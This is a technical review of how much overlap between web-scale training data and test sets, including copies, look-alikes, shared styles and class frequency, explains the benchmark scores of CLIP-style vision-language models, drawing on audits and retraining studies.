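Comparing perceptual hashes takes less computation. A perceptual hash is a short code that changes little when someone resizes a picture. *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes using 64-bit hashes of this kind to remove benchmark images before training the Keye-VL model. It reports that 3,459 samples in one openly available training collection duplicated images from MMBench, a multiple-choice test of image understanding.

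Checking detected matches by hand can greatly change the measured overlap. *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026) reports a search for 25,417 test images in a training set drawn from three public web collections. The detector flagged 1,195 pairs, but manual inspection confirmed only 15 overlapping test images, or 0.06%. Without the inspection, the reported overlap could have been almost 5%. Removing the 15 images changed the average scores of three models by at most 0.02 points. The risk of false matches is greatest when all the images in a test set look alike, as medical scans do. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) warns that scans showing the same view of two patients can be mistaken for copies.

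### CLIP's audit of 35 datasets

Developers can delete test images from the training data before training or, as Radford and colleagues did, leave them in and measure the effect afterwards. Deleting them guarantees clean results only on tests that the developers thought of in advance.

"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" divided each of 35 test sets into "Overlap", the images with a match in CLIP's pretraining data, and "Clean", the rest. The researchers chose the similarity threshold for a match separately for each dataset, after looking at the matches. They estimated how much the overlap inflated accuracy by subtracting CLIP's accuracy on Clean from its accuracy on the whole test set.

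It helps to write this out. Let *f* be the overlap, *A*ₒ the accuracy on the overlapping images and *A*꜀ the accuracy on the clean ones. Accuracy on the whole test set is the weighted average

$$A = f A_o + (1-f) A_c$$

and subtracting the clean accuracy from both sides gives

$$\text{inflation} = A - A_c = f\,(A_o - A_c)$$

Test images that were in the training data raise overall accuracy substantially only if there are enough of them and the model does better on them than on other images.

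The overlap was small on most datasets, with a median of 2.2% and a mean of 3.2%. The detector found none on nine datasets. Some of these consist of synthetic or specialised images that people rarely post, such as MNIST's digits. Two others, ObjectNet and Hateful Memes, contain pictures made after OpenAI had collected CLIP's data, so any match there would have been a false alarm, and finding none is a useful check on the detector.

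Overlap with the training data inflated accuracy by more than 0.1 points on only seven of the 35 datasets. The largest increase was 0.6 points, on the bird dataset Birdsnap, where the overlap was 12.1%. Country211, which tests whether a model can identify where a photograph was taken, had the largest overlap, 21.5%, but gained 0.2 points.

Two of the gains were statistically significant after correction for the number of datasets tested, but copies may also have affected accuracy on the others. In a test set of 10,000 images, an overlap of 2.2% is 220 images. If the model gets about 80% of them right, the standard error is 2.7 points, so a real advantage of five points on the copies could easily go undetected. That advantage would add only 0.11 points to accuracy on the full test set. The audit is therefore a poor way to test whether CLIP memorized any test images, though it is much better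 for testing whether the copies it found affect the overall score.

Earlier work at Google reached a similar conclusion. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017) reports that 5,536 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images had near-duplicates in JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of 300 million images. Removing near-duplicates from the validation sets did not change the trends in the results. For the main model in *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), the developers deleted fewer than 50,000 duplicate images from JFT-300M before training. In other experiments they removed the duplicates from the test sets after training, which barely affected the results. The models in both papers were also trained on labelled examples from the target datasets, so their scores aren't zero-shot, but the method for measuring the effect of duplicates is the same.

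### Copies that come without the answer

For the two datasets with the most overlap, the formula gives an estimate of how much better CLIP did on copied images. On Birdsnap, an overlap of 12.1% inflated accuracy by 0.6 points, which implies that CLIP did about 5 points better on the copies. On Country211, it did only about 1 point better.

The effect on Country211 is probably small because many of the captions leave out the location. Learning to match a holiday photograph with "me and Ana at sunset" doesn't help CLIP choose between a prompt that names Peru and one that names Portugal. People who post pictures of birds presumably name the species more often, though Radford and colleagues don't report how often the captions of Birdsnap images did.

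A copy of a test image in the training data can lower accuracy if the copy has a different label. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) found 789 ImageNet validation images with identical copies in ImageNet's own training set. For 778 of these, the training copy had a different label from the validation copy. ResNet-50, a network trained on those labels, got 29% of the 778 right, compared with 81% of the images without an identical copy. It got all 11 images with matching labels right. By the formula, this 1.6% overlap lowered its score by 0.8 points.

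Some of that loss would have occurred without memorisation. A picture that two annotators labelled differently is probably ambiguous, so a network that had never seen it would often choose the wrong label. But if both labels fit equally well, such a network should be right about half the time. ResNet-50 was right 29% of the time, which suggests that it had learned the training label and repeated it.

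An overlap figure based on images alone doesn't show how many test answers were in the training data. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a filter that removes a training example only if its image matches a test image and the wording of its question and answer also overlaps with the test's. Many datasets reuse the same pictures with different questions, so deleting every image match would throw away legitimate training data. For zero-shot classification, the equivalent would be to count the training copies of test images whose captions contain the class name, which the CLIP audit did not do.

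### The same measurement on public data

CLIP's training data is unpublished, but outsiders can search LAION-400M, the dataset OpenCLIP was trained on. Ramos and colleagues searched it for images from five benchmarks by comparing CLIP embeddings. They counted a pair of images as identical if the cosine similarity was 0.98 or above, and as near-identical if it was between 0.95 and 0.98.

| Benchmark | Test images with an identical or near-identical match in LAION-400M |
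|---|---|
| OpenImages | 10.67% |
| TextCaps | 9.60% |
| ImageNet | 4.64% |
| COCO | 4.59% |
| Flickr30k | 1.81% |

They then compared OpenCLIP's accuracy within ImageNet's validation set. It scored 67.65% on the 2,281 images with a match and 53.54% on the rest, a difference of 14.11 points. It scored 54.84% on a random sample of 2,281 images.

A 14-point difference sounds alarming. The 2,281 images are only 4.56% of the 50,000, however, so

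$$\text{inflation} = 0.0456 \times 14.11 \approx 0.64 \text{ points}$$

This agrees with OpenCLIP's scores, which were 54.18% on the full validation set and 53.54% without the matches. Ramos and colleagues call leakage "a serious threat to fair model evaluation". That concern is reasonable when comparing two models half a point apart, but an effect of 0.64 points explains little of why a model scores 95%.

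### How many copies would a near-perfect score need?

Suppose a model would get 70% on a dataset without any copies, and we want to know whether copies alone could have raised its score to 95%. The most favourable assumption is that the model answers every copied image correctly. Then

$$95 = 100f + 70(1-f), \qquad f = \frac{95-70}{100-70} \approx 0.83$$

For a model that scores 70% on unseen images to reach 95%, about 83% of the test set would have to be in its training data, and the model would have to classify all of those images correctly. If its accuracy on copied images were only 14 points higher, as measured for OpenCLIP, training on the entire test set would raise its accuracy to 84%.

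| Accuracy without copies | Overlap needed to reach 95%, with every copy answered correctly |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 70% | 83% |
| 80% | 75% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 94% | 17% |

The last row is the realistic case. Copies of test images in the training data might account for the last percentage point of an already very high score, and could decide which of two leading models ranks first. They can't give a mediocre classifier an excellent score unless most of the test set has leaked.

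Test sets do occasionally overlap heavily with training data. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026) reports that 401 of the 558 test images (71.9%) in KTVIC, a set of Vietnamese captioned photographs, had near-duplicates in the training images of another Vietnamese dataset. This made the original test nearly useless for a model trained on the other dataset. The developers removed the duplicates and, because so few test images remained, also evaluated on what was left of KTVIC's training images. This overlap was between two curated datasets, and the search found it immediately. None of the published searches of web-scale data described above found nearly as large an overlap for a well-known classification dataset.

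But a search can miss copies. Ramos and colleagues tested their thresholds on Flickr30k photographs that they had flipped, rotated, cropped, blurred or recoloured. Every unaltered photograph passed the 0.95 threshold, but only 16% of the altered ones did. Radford and colleagues also say they had no practical way to check how many copies their detector missed among 400 million images.

Missed copies make the measured overlap too small. They also leave copied images in the "clean" group, which raises that group's accuracy and hides some of the difference between the groups. Still, if the search of LAION-400M had caught only 16% of all copies of ImageNet's validation images, the true overlap would be about 29%, which would be a serious problem for the benchmark but is far below 83%. The 16% assumption is also pessimistic, because the test included drastic changes, such as inverted colours and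 images turned by 135 degrees, that are probably rare on the web.

### Are the copied images easier to begin with?

The inflation formula uses accuracy on the clean images to estimate how accurate the model would have been on the copied ones if it had never seen them. There is no good reason to expect the two to match. Photographs that spread widely may show famous or typical objects, which would make them easy for any model, or they may be odd in some way that makes them hard.

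Radford and colleagues found that CLIP did about 20 points worse on the overlapping images in Kinetics-700, a video dataset, because many of them were black frames from transitions between scenes. The detector matched these frames because they look alike, but they show no action to recognise. On CIFAR-100, whose pictures are tiny, many of the supposed duplicates were pictures of different small birds or planes.

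*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) criticises the CLIP audit on these grounds, calling it "not rigorous", but offers an alternative with the same weakness. The researchers used one of CLIP's image encoders to look for matches between several test sets and YFCC100M, the Flickr collection that supplied part of CLIP's data, and removed the matching pictures from the test sets. Accuracy fell on ImageNetV2, a newer collection made to resemble ImageNet, and rose on Stylized ImageNet, whose pictures have artificial textures. The researchers took the fall as a sign that overlap had helped CLIP, but the removed pictures could equally have been easy. The rise suggests that the pictures removed from Stylized ImageNet were hard.

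To separate memory from difficulty, let *u* be the accuracy that an unexposed but otherwise equal model would get on the copied images. Then

$$A_o - A_c = \underbrace{(A_o - u)}_{\text{effect of exposure}} + \underbrace{(u - A_c)}_{\text{difference in difficulty}}$$

and the true inflation is *f*(*A*ₒ − *u*). If an unexposed OpenCLIP would have scored 60% on the 2,281 matched images, the inflation is 0.35 points instead of 0.64. If the images were unusually hard and it would have scored 45%, the inflation is 1.03. Even in the absurd case where it would have got every one of them wrong, the inflation is only 3.1 points. This limit holds for any difference in difficulty, provided that the search found most of the copies.

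Ramos and colleagues used a random sample as a control, which shows that 2,281 images drawn by chance would not score 67.65%. But the sample doesn't have the same mix of classes or the same difficulty as the matched images, so it doesn't settle how much accuracy comes from test images that were in the training data.

Their other figures suggest that OpenCLIP did better on the matched images in large part because they were easier. The 2,281 matches seem to include 271 identical images, since the reported accuracies only add up if they do. OpenCLIP got 60.15% of the identical images right, about 6 points more than on the rest of the validation set. It must then have got about 68.7% of the other 2,010 matches right, which were near-identical. If memorisation explained the advantage, exact copies should have helped at least as much as approximate ones. The sample of 271 is small, with a margin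 of error of about six points either way, but accuracy was still lower on the exact copies.

A more likely explanation is that many of the near-identical matches aren't copies. Ramos and colleagues say that such pairs often show the same person or object in a different pose. A web-trained model should find an object easy to recognize if the web has many similar photographs of it. High accuracy on those objects would still come from the training data, but from similar images rather than leaked test images.

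Their experiment on matching pictures to captions gives more support to memorisation. OpenCLIP had to pick the right caption for each Flickr30k photograph from 31,783 captions. It ranked the right one first for 45.6% of photographs with an identical copy in LAION-400M, against 36.0% of those without. For photographs with a near-identical copy, the advantage was only 1.9 points, well within the variation between runs. Results on the copied photographs also varied less between runs, which Ramos and colleagues attribute to the model's familiarity with them. Overlap between the runs could also explain this, because fewer than 600 photographs in Flickr30k had any match and each run drew 200, so the runs on copied photographs must have had many pictures in common.

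### Detectors disagree about the overlap

The other half of the estimate, the overlap itself, varies widely between studies. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, also searched LAION-400M for ImageNet's validation images. They too compared CLIP embeddings, but used a different version of CLIP, and flagged pairs less than 0.05 apart. If distance means one minus the cosine similarity, this is the same as the 0.95 similarity cut-off. They found 70 images, or 0.14%, where Ramos and colleagues found 2,281.

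Both groups also searched ImageNet's own training set, for which the Google researchers had published a count in 2017.

| Detector | Matches in ImageNet's training set | Matches in LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, similarity of at least 0.95 (2025) | 1,680 | 2,281 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16+, distance below 0.05 (2023) | 1,336 | 70 |
| Features from an image network (2017) | 890 | Not searched |

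The three counts for ImageNet's training set are within a factor of two of each other, but the two counts for LAION-400M differ by a factor of 33, so a generally stricter threshold can't fully explain the gap. Dead links had reduced Mayilvahanan and colleagues' copy of LAION-400M to 377 million images, but that loss is far too small to explain it either.

False matches may account for some of the overlap that Ramos and colleagues report between LAION-400M and ImageNet. LAION-400M is about 300 times as large as ImageNet's training set, so each test image has 300 times as many chances of a false match. With 407 million comparisons per test image, a detector that wrongly matched one pair in ten billion would flag about 4% of a test set, which is almost the whole reported overlap. Their trial on Flickr30k can't rule out an error rate this high, because the rate of false matches at the 0.95 threshold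 was as high as 2 in 10 million. They also had to rely on embeddings supplied with LAION-400M, which did not quite match the ones they computed for the test images until they changed how they resized the images.

In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) used a third method, a perceptual hash, to check OpenCLIP's test sets against its training data, and got a different result. They describe it as "no or very little overlap", while Ramos and colleagues summarise the same check as an overlap of 1% to 5%.

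If the lower count is right, exposure hardly affected OpenCLIP's ImageNet score. The 70 leaked images could have added at most 0.14 points, even if the model would otherwise have got them all wrong. With the higher count of 2,281, the limit is 3.1 points. The counts differ enough to make any single overlap percentage doubtful, but even the higher limit is small compared with the 25 points in the example above.

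Overlap also varies between test sets with the same classes. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found matches in LAION-400M for 1,553 of the 50,889 drawings in ImageNet-Sketch (3.1%) and for none of the 18,574 photographs in ObjectNet. ImageNet's training set contained matches for only 18 of the drawings. Low overlap on ordinary photographs therefore does not guarantee low overlap on a test of unfamiliar styles.

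### Retraining without the copies

The most direct way to measure how much the copies contributed is to remove them from the training data, retrain the model and test it on the same images. Because retraining is expensive, most audits only split the test set into overlapping and clean images and compare accuracy on the two, without a model trained without the copies. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did retrain CLIP, but they removed a wider class of similar images rather than duplicates alone.

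In *FineVision*, Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of removing test images from the training data of models that answer questions about images. FineVision is an open collection of 24 million training examples from about 200 public datasets. The researchers searched it and three similar collections for images from 66 benchmarks, then trained a small model of 460 million parameters on each collection with and without the matching images.

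| Training collection | Training images flagged as matches | Drop in average score after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| The Cauldron | 3.05% | 2.8 points |
| Cambrian-7M | 2.29% | 3.7 points |
| LLaVA-OneVision (data) | 2.15% | 2.7 points |
| FineVision | 1.02% | 1.6 points |

These drops are several times larger than any in the CLIP audit. The percentages can't be used in the inflation formula, though, because they are shares of the *training* images and the formula needs the share of the *test* images. In FineVision, 1.02% of the 17.3 million images is about 176,000, which could be thousands of copies of a few test images or one copy each of many. The percentages also don't match the order of the drops, since The Cauldron had the highest percentage of flagged images and Cambrian-7M had the largest drop.

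There are good reasons to expect a larger effect in this setting. The training examples are questions with answers, so a copied image may come with the answer to the test question, which a web caption often lacks. The collections are also much smaller than a web crawl, so each test image makes up a larger share of the training data. However, the 11 benchmarks in the average mostly test skills such as reading charts and documents, and none is a classic classification dataset.

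Leaked test images may not explain the whole drop. Wiedmann and colleagues show that their detector, at a threshold of 0.95, matched charts that shared a template but contained different numbers. Removing these charts also removes useful training examples of the kind of chart that appears in the test. They acknowledge that a flag is not proof of contamination, and they released FineVision with the flagged images still in it. They report no control run in which they removed the same number of unflagged images of the same kinds, so the drops of 1.6 to 3.7 points combine the effect of removing leaked test images with the effect of removing ordinary training material.

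## Do similar images, styles and concepts in the training data explain the scores?

Besides copies of test images, a web crawl contains close look-alikes, other images in the same style and many more pictures of the same classes. Researchers have studied the effect of each, in some cases by removing the material and retraining CLIP. Close look-alikes explain only a few points of accuracy, but images in the same style explain more than half of CLIP's accuracy on drawings and paintings. The number of times a class appears in the training data also predicts accuracy, though the relationship is less regular than the best-known paper on the subject suggests.

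The retraining studies rely heavily on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of 200 of them. Both are out-of-distribution (OOD) for a model trained on ImageNet, because their style differs from its photographs. CLIP does far better on them than ImageNet-trained models do. The web is full of drawings, so CLIP may already be familiar with the style, though many researchers took its higher scores as a sign that it generalises to unfamiliar styles.

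### Removing the closest look-alikes

In the 2023 study that also counted duplicates, Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured how close a training set comes to each test image. The nearest-neighbour similarity of a test image *t* to a training set *D* is

$$s(t, D) = \max_{x \in D} \cos(v_t, v_x)$$

where *v* is an image's embedding from a CLIP image network. This number predicts accuracy well. CLIP correctly classified about 35% of the ImageNet-Sketch drawings whose nearest neighbour had a similarity of only 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a similarity close to 1.

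That correlation doesn't show that the neighbours helped, because drawings with close look-alikes may be easier to classify anyway, just as copied photographs may be. So the researchers removed images from the training data and retrained. To save computation, they started from LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without its internal near-duplicates. Training on it gives almost the same accuracy.

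They first removed 50, 100 or 150 million images, starting with those most similar to the test set. Accuracy fell much faster than when they removed the same number at random. However, removing 50 million images that resemble ImageNet also removes a great deal of ordinary training material. Removing the 100 million least similar images did not reduce accuracy, so the benchmark scores depend mostly on the relevant half of the collection.

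A more precise experiment needed a rule for which images were too similar. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used ImageNet's own training photographs as the standard. They call the full set of nearest-neighbour similarities between a training set and a test set the similarity gap, and they gave the large collection the same gap as ImageNet:

1. Add ImageNet's training photographs to LAION-200M, with captions such as "a photo of a violin".
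2. For each test image, find its similarity to the nearest ImageNet training photograph.
3. Delete every LAION image that is more similar to the test image than that.
4. Train CLIP from scratch on the remaining images.

If the ImageNet photograph nearest to a drawing of a violin has a similarity of 0.6, for example, every LAION image with a similarity above 0.6 to that drawing is removed. The remaining collection is still more than 100 times as large as ImageNet, but it contains no image more similar to a given test image than the nearest ImageNet photograph is.

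| Test set | Images removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.34 million | 50.21% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet-R | 5.74 million | 72.90% | 69.48% |
| ImageNet validation | 0.38 million | 68.66% | 68.62% |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.27 million | 59.70% | 59.84% |
| ObjectNet | 0.27 million | 43.99% | 43.73% |

Each row describes a separate model, tested on the set whose look-alikes the researchers had removed from its training data. The model trained without the ImageNet-Sketch look-alikes lost 5.4 points on the drawings and almost nothing on ImageNet's validation photographs, where it scored 68.34%. The smaller training set is unlikely to explain the loss, since the researchers removed only about 4% of the images.

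An ImageNet-trained model with the same validation accuracy would be expected to get roughly 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP trained without the close look-alikes got 44.78%, an advantage of about 31 points. With the look-alikes, the advantage was about 36 points, so they explain around 15% of CLIP's advantage on these drawings.

The result for ImageNet's validation photographs is weaker than it looks, because the pruned collection still contained ImageNet's training photographs, which came from the same sources and had been selected in the same way. A few hundred thousand web images would probably add little to that. The result therefore shows only that LAION's closest look-alikes don't matter to a model also trained on ImageNet's training photographs. However, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found similar trends when they left those photographs out.

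The experiment supports the claim that CLIP generalises to new *images*, since CLIP can recognise a drawing without having trained on anything very close to it. But it doesn't test whether CLIP generalises to new *styles*. Mayilvahanan and colleagues point out that removing images similar to a sketch of a dog leaves sketches of other animals in the data. Other sketches of dogs can also stay if they differ enough from those in the test.

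### Training on photographs alone

Testing for domain exposure requires removing the whole style from the training data. Much the same team did this a year later in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They sorted LAION-200M into natural images, renditions and ambiguous images according to texture. An image that preserves fine texture counts as natural, even if it is a high-quality computer render. An image with flat or simplified texture, such as a sketch, a painting or clip art, counts as a rendition.

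An annotator labelled 19,000 LAION images by this rule, and the team trained classifiers on 13,000 of them. They set the classifiers' thresholds so that each label, natural or rendition, was correct 98% of the time on a validation set. At these strict thresholds, the classifiers missed more than half of the images of each kind. About 64% of LAION-200M ended up as ambiguous. The rest became LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million.

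The test sets needed cleaning too. Of 1,000 ImageNet-R images the annotator checked, 22 were natural and 119 were ambiguous, so the team ran the same classifiers on the test sets and kept only the clear cases.

They then trained CLIP on different mixtures of the same total size and averaged its accuracy over several cleaned test sets of each kind.

| Training data (about 57 million images) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
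|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 36.99% | 39.58% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images replaced by renditions | 38.58% | 42.07% |

Training on photographs alone cut accuracy on renditions by more than half, from 39.58% to 17.81%, and slightly raised accuracy on photographs. Accuracy on renditions fell by a similar proportion at every training-set size tested, from 4 million to 57 million images. On most of the rendition tests, the model trained on photographs was about 0.4 times as accurate as a model trained on a random sample.

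The strict filter removed ambiguous images as well as renditions, but the loss of the ambiguous images does not explain the drop in accuracy. The mixtures in the last two rows also contain no ambiguous images, and putting clear renditions back in was enough to restore all of the lost accuracy.

Filtering by style may also change which objects appear. If people mostly post drawings of some classes, LAION-Natural will contain few examples of those classes. The team didn't control for this and expects the two subsets to differ. This could account for some of the 22 points, but it probably isn't the main cause, because a model that had lost many classes should also have done worse on photographs.

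CLIP did show some generalisation to new styles, since an accuracy of 17.81% is far above chance on tests with hundreds of classes. Models with more photographs in their training data also needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. But unfamiliar styles are harder for CLIP than its scores on ImageNet-Sketch suggest, at least for models of this size. No model in the study was trained on billions of photographs, and the steady ratio between 4 and 57 million is only indirect evidence about training at that scale.

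### Why the two results fit together

The 2024 paper says that its result "directly challenges" the 2023 one. The measurements don't conflict, because the 2023 experiment left most of the renditions in place. When the 2024 team ran its new classifiers on the most heavily pruned dataset from 2023, at least 6.4% of the images (more than 11 million) were still renditions, compared with at least 7.9% before pruning. Pruning against ImageNet-R had removed only about 15% of the clear renditions.

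So CLIP needs drawings in its training data, but not a close match for each test drawing. This weakens an interpretation in the 2023 paper, where Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that CLIP uses the scale and diversity of its data to learn features that generalise better. That may be true, but part of that diversity was millions of images in the style of the test. The comparison with 14% was also between a model trained on many drawings and models trained on very few, since clear renditions make up about 0.4% of ImageNet's training set.

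This kind of exposure matters much less for the older photographic datasets. Oxford Pets, Food-101 and Stanford Cars consist of ordinary photographs, and all web-trained models are trained on huge numbers of them, so a high score isn't evidence that a model can handle a new style. Leaving renditions out of the training data didn't hurt accuracy on photographs, so the high scores on these datasets must come from the photographs and captions in the training data.

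### Can CLIP combine a known class with a known style?

A model trained on photographs of dogs and sketches of cats might be able to recognise a sketch of a dog, even if it saw no sketches of dogs in training. Researchers call this compositional generalisation. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested it in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* by building training sets in which they controlled both the styles and the classes.

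Researchers trained CLIP on captioned photographs covering all the test classes, then added images in other styles from DomainNet, which shows the same objects as photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and crude doodles ("quickdraw"). The test images were always sketches of the same held-out classes.

| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on the held-out sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
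| The four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The four other styles, plus sketches of other classes on the test's list of answers | 28.1% |
| The four other styles, plus sketches of classes not on that list | 36.9% |
| The four other styles, plus sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3% |

Training on other styles alone closed 43% of the gap between the worst and best results. Adding sketches of objects outside the tested classes raised this to 70%. These models had never trained on a sketch of a tested class, so a model can get most of the benefit of domain exposure without seeing the tested classes in that domain.

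In the third row, adding sketches unexpectedly made the model slightly worse. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut. If every sketch in training shows one of a certain group of classes, the model may learn that sketches belong to that group and choose wrongly when a sketch shows a new class. The fourth row supports this explanation, because the sketches there couldn't lead the model to any wrong answer on the list.

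Transfer between styles failed for Quickdraw doodles. A model trained with doodles of some classes correctly classified 50.7% of doodles of those classes, but only 1.7% of doodles of the others. Removing the style from the captions didn't help. The researchers found that the network processed doodles differently from images in other styles, even in its intermediate layers. They argue that a model can transfer a class between styles only if it processes those styles similarly.

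Kempf and colleagues suggest that this kind of recombination explains why pruning look-alikes lowered scores so little in 2023, though they say other explanations are possible. The data left after pruning still contained sketches of many other things, much like the data in the fourth row. Kempf and colleagues' training sets held between about half a million and 10 million images, so the percentages may not hold for web-scale datasets. Line drawings also weren't entirely new to the model, because the training data without "sketches" still included clip art and doodles, so 30.1% may overstate how well it handles a style it has never seen.

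A good score on ImageNet-Sketch is therefore still evidence that a model generalises to new *combinations* of class and style, provided the styles are not too different, but it is poor evidence that the model generalises to styles absent from its training data.

### How often a class appears

Nearly every web-trained model has concept exposure to the classes in the usual datasets, so the useful question is how much exposure a model needs. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 evaluation datasets appear in five training collections of 3 million to 400 million image-text pairs. The concepts were class names, such as "tench" or "churro", in the classification datasets and nouns from captions and prompts in the others.

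Unlike VL-Taboo, which counted class names in captions only, Udandarao and colleagues checked the pictures too:

1. They reduced the words in each caption to their dictionary forms and indexed them. A concept of several words counts as present if every one of its words is in the caption.
2. They ran an image-tagging model, RAM++, over every picture. It received a short description of each concept written by GPT-4, and they accepted only tags to which it gave a probability of at least 0.7.
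3. They counted the pairs in which caption and picture both matched the concept.

They then compared these counts with the zero-shot accuracy of CLIP models on each concept. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

$$A(f) \approx a + b \log_{10} f$$

Here *f* is the number of matching pairs and *b* is the gain in accuracy for each tenfold increase. If accuracy on a concept rises a few points with 100 examples, it will take 1,000 to rise by about the same amount again and 10,000 for the next step. The phrase "exponential data" in the title refers to this growth. The same pattern appeared when models matched pictures with captions, and in 24 models that generate images from text.

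The average accuracies for one type of image network, ViT-B/16, make the relation easier to judge.

| Matching pairs counted | CC-3M (3 million pairs) | CC-12M (12 million) | YFCC-15M (15 million) | LAION-400M (400 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3% | 16.5% | 20.8% | 51.8% |
| 1–10 | 12.0% | 25.6% | 25.1% | 52.1% |
| 10–100 | 17.2% | 32.1% | 29.7% | 57.1% |
| 100–1,000 | 27.5% | 45.7% | 38.7% | 61.3% |
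| 1,000–10,000 | 39.2% | 57.1% | 46.0% | 70.7% |

Within each column, more common concepts get higher accuracy, but the differences between columns are just as large. For concepts with 100 to 1,000 matching pairs, accuracy is 27.5% for the model trained on CC-3M and 61.3% for the one trained on LAION-400M. The number of pairs counted for those concepts is about the same for both models, so it can't explain the gap. The LAION-400M model even does better on concepts with a count of zero than the CC-3M model does on concepts with thousands of examples.

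The 51.8% in the top row is weak evidence that CLIP recognises classes it has never seen, though it looks like a serious problem for the claim that there is no zero-shot ability without large amounts of data on a concept. Udandarao and colleagues left the zero-count concepts out of their main plots because the counts are noisy, and they report that the trend persists when these concepts are included. They were right to be cautious, because the counting method is strict. For the concept "1993 Volvo 240 Sedan", it excludes a caption that reads "my old Volvo 240" because two of the words are missing. In 400 million pairs, it could miss hundreds of relevant examples. The 51.8% is still good evidence that the count alone is a poor guide to what the model can do.

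In the table's LAION-400M column, the steepest step is 9.4 points for a tenfold increase in examples. Even at that rate, going from 70.7% to 95% would take very roughly 400 times as many examples. Better data and larger models, which raise accuracy at every concept count, are a more plausible explanation for near-perfect scores than more examples of each concept.

### Is frequency the cause?

Common concepts may also be easier because having more examples makes a close look-alike of a test image more likely. The apparent effect of frequency could therefore come from similar images. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues used the pruning method from 2023 to remove 50 million images from LAION-200M and trained a model on the rest. Accuracy fell, but the relation with frequency persisted.

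The team writes in the main text that it removed the images most similar to the test sets, but according to the appendix, it measured similarity only to ImageNet's validation images. Many close matches to the aircraft, flower or bird images in the other datasets could have stayed in the training data. The control is useful for ImageNet but leaves the question partly open for the other 16 classification datasets.

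The second control was a model that other researchers had trained on 30 million artificial images with artificial captions. Accuracy again rose with frequency. None of these training images came from the web, so ordinary copies of test photographs can't explain the trend. The artificial collection also has a different mix of concepts, whereas concepts that are rare in one web collection tend to be rare in the others, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.97.

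Neither control fully accounts for some concepts being harder to recognize than others. Rare concepts are often narrow ones, such as a species of finch or a variant of an airliner, and telling them apart from similar ones is hard even for a model trained on plenty of examples. Isolating the effect of frequency would require changing the number of examples of a class and retraining, much as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did with similar images. Udandarao and colleagues didn't do this, so the slope of their line reflects both the benefit of more examples and the greater ease of common classes.

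In the two smaller Conceptual Captions collections, CC-3M and CC-12M, accuracy dips for the most frequent concepts. Udandarao and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous words such as "watch", "bear" and "fly", and to broad ones such as "dog", whose pictures vary widely.

*On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) partially replicates this result with attributes instead of objects. It compared groups such as colour, texture and camera angle in two OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-400M. The models generally did better on groups whose terms appear more often in captions. The comparison has the same weakness, since naming a colour may simply be easier than naming a texture.

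### New combinations of familiar objects

No training set is large enough to include examples of every combination of objects. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used the same counting method to find photographs and captions whose objects had each appeared in the training data, but never all in the same photograph-caption pair. Depending on the training set, these made up 17–44% of the examples in a task where the model had to find the right photograph for a caption.

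CLIP did about as well on these new combinations as on known ones. The reverse task, finding the right caption for a photograph, showed a slightly larger difference. Performance on the new combinations also rose with the average frequency of the objects, for which Wiedemer and colleagues used the geometric mean:

$$f_{\text{avg}} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} f(o_i)\right)^{1/n}$$

If one object appears 10,000 times and another 100 times, the geometric mean is 1,000, while the ordinary average is 5,050. The geometric mean gives the rarer object more weight, which fits the idea that a model can only find a picture of a ladle and a poodle if it has learned both.

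This is evidence of generalisation, but some of the "new combinations" are only partly new. A scene with five objects counts as new if no training pair contained all five, even if many contained four of them. Wiedemer and colleagues mention partial combinations as an open question. The image tagger can also miss objects, so some combinations counted as new may have been in the data. The result concerns objects that appear in the same scene. The researchers expect harder cases, such as assigning the right attribute to each of several objects, to be less predictable.

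### Rare classes

If high scores on the old datasets depend on concepts being common in the training data, scores should be lower on rare concepts. Udandarao and colleagues tested this with a dataset called Let It Wag!. They chose 290 of the least frequent concepts in LAION-400M, including the wormsnake, the tropical kingbird and eggnog. The median concept had fewer than 100 matching image-text pairs. They collected 130,000 images from web searches limited to pictures after January 2023, removed duplicates and checked the labels by hand. The date limit makes it less likely, but not impossible, that the older training sets included the test images.

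All 40 CLIP-type models tested did worse on Let It Wag! than on ImageNet. The paper's text reports drops of up to 20 points, but its full results include much larger ones.

| Model and training data | ImageNet | Let It Wag! | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI's CLIP data | 75.5% | 45.3% | 30.2 |
| ViT-L/14, CommonPool | 76.4% | 47.0% | 29.4 |
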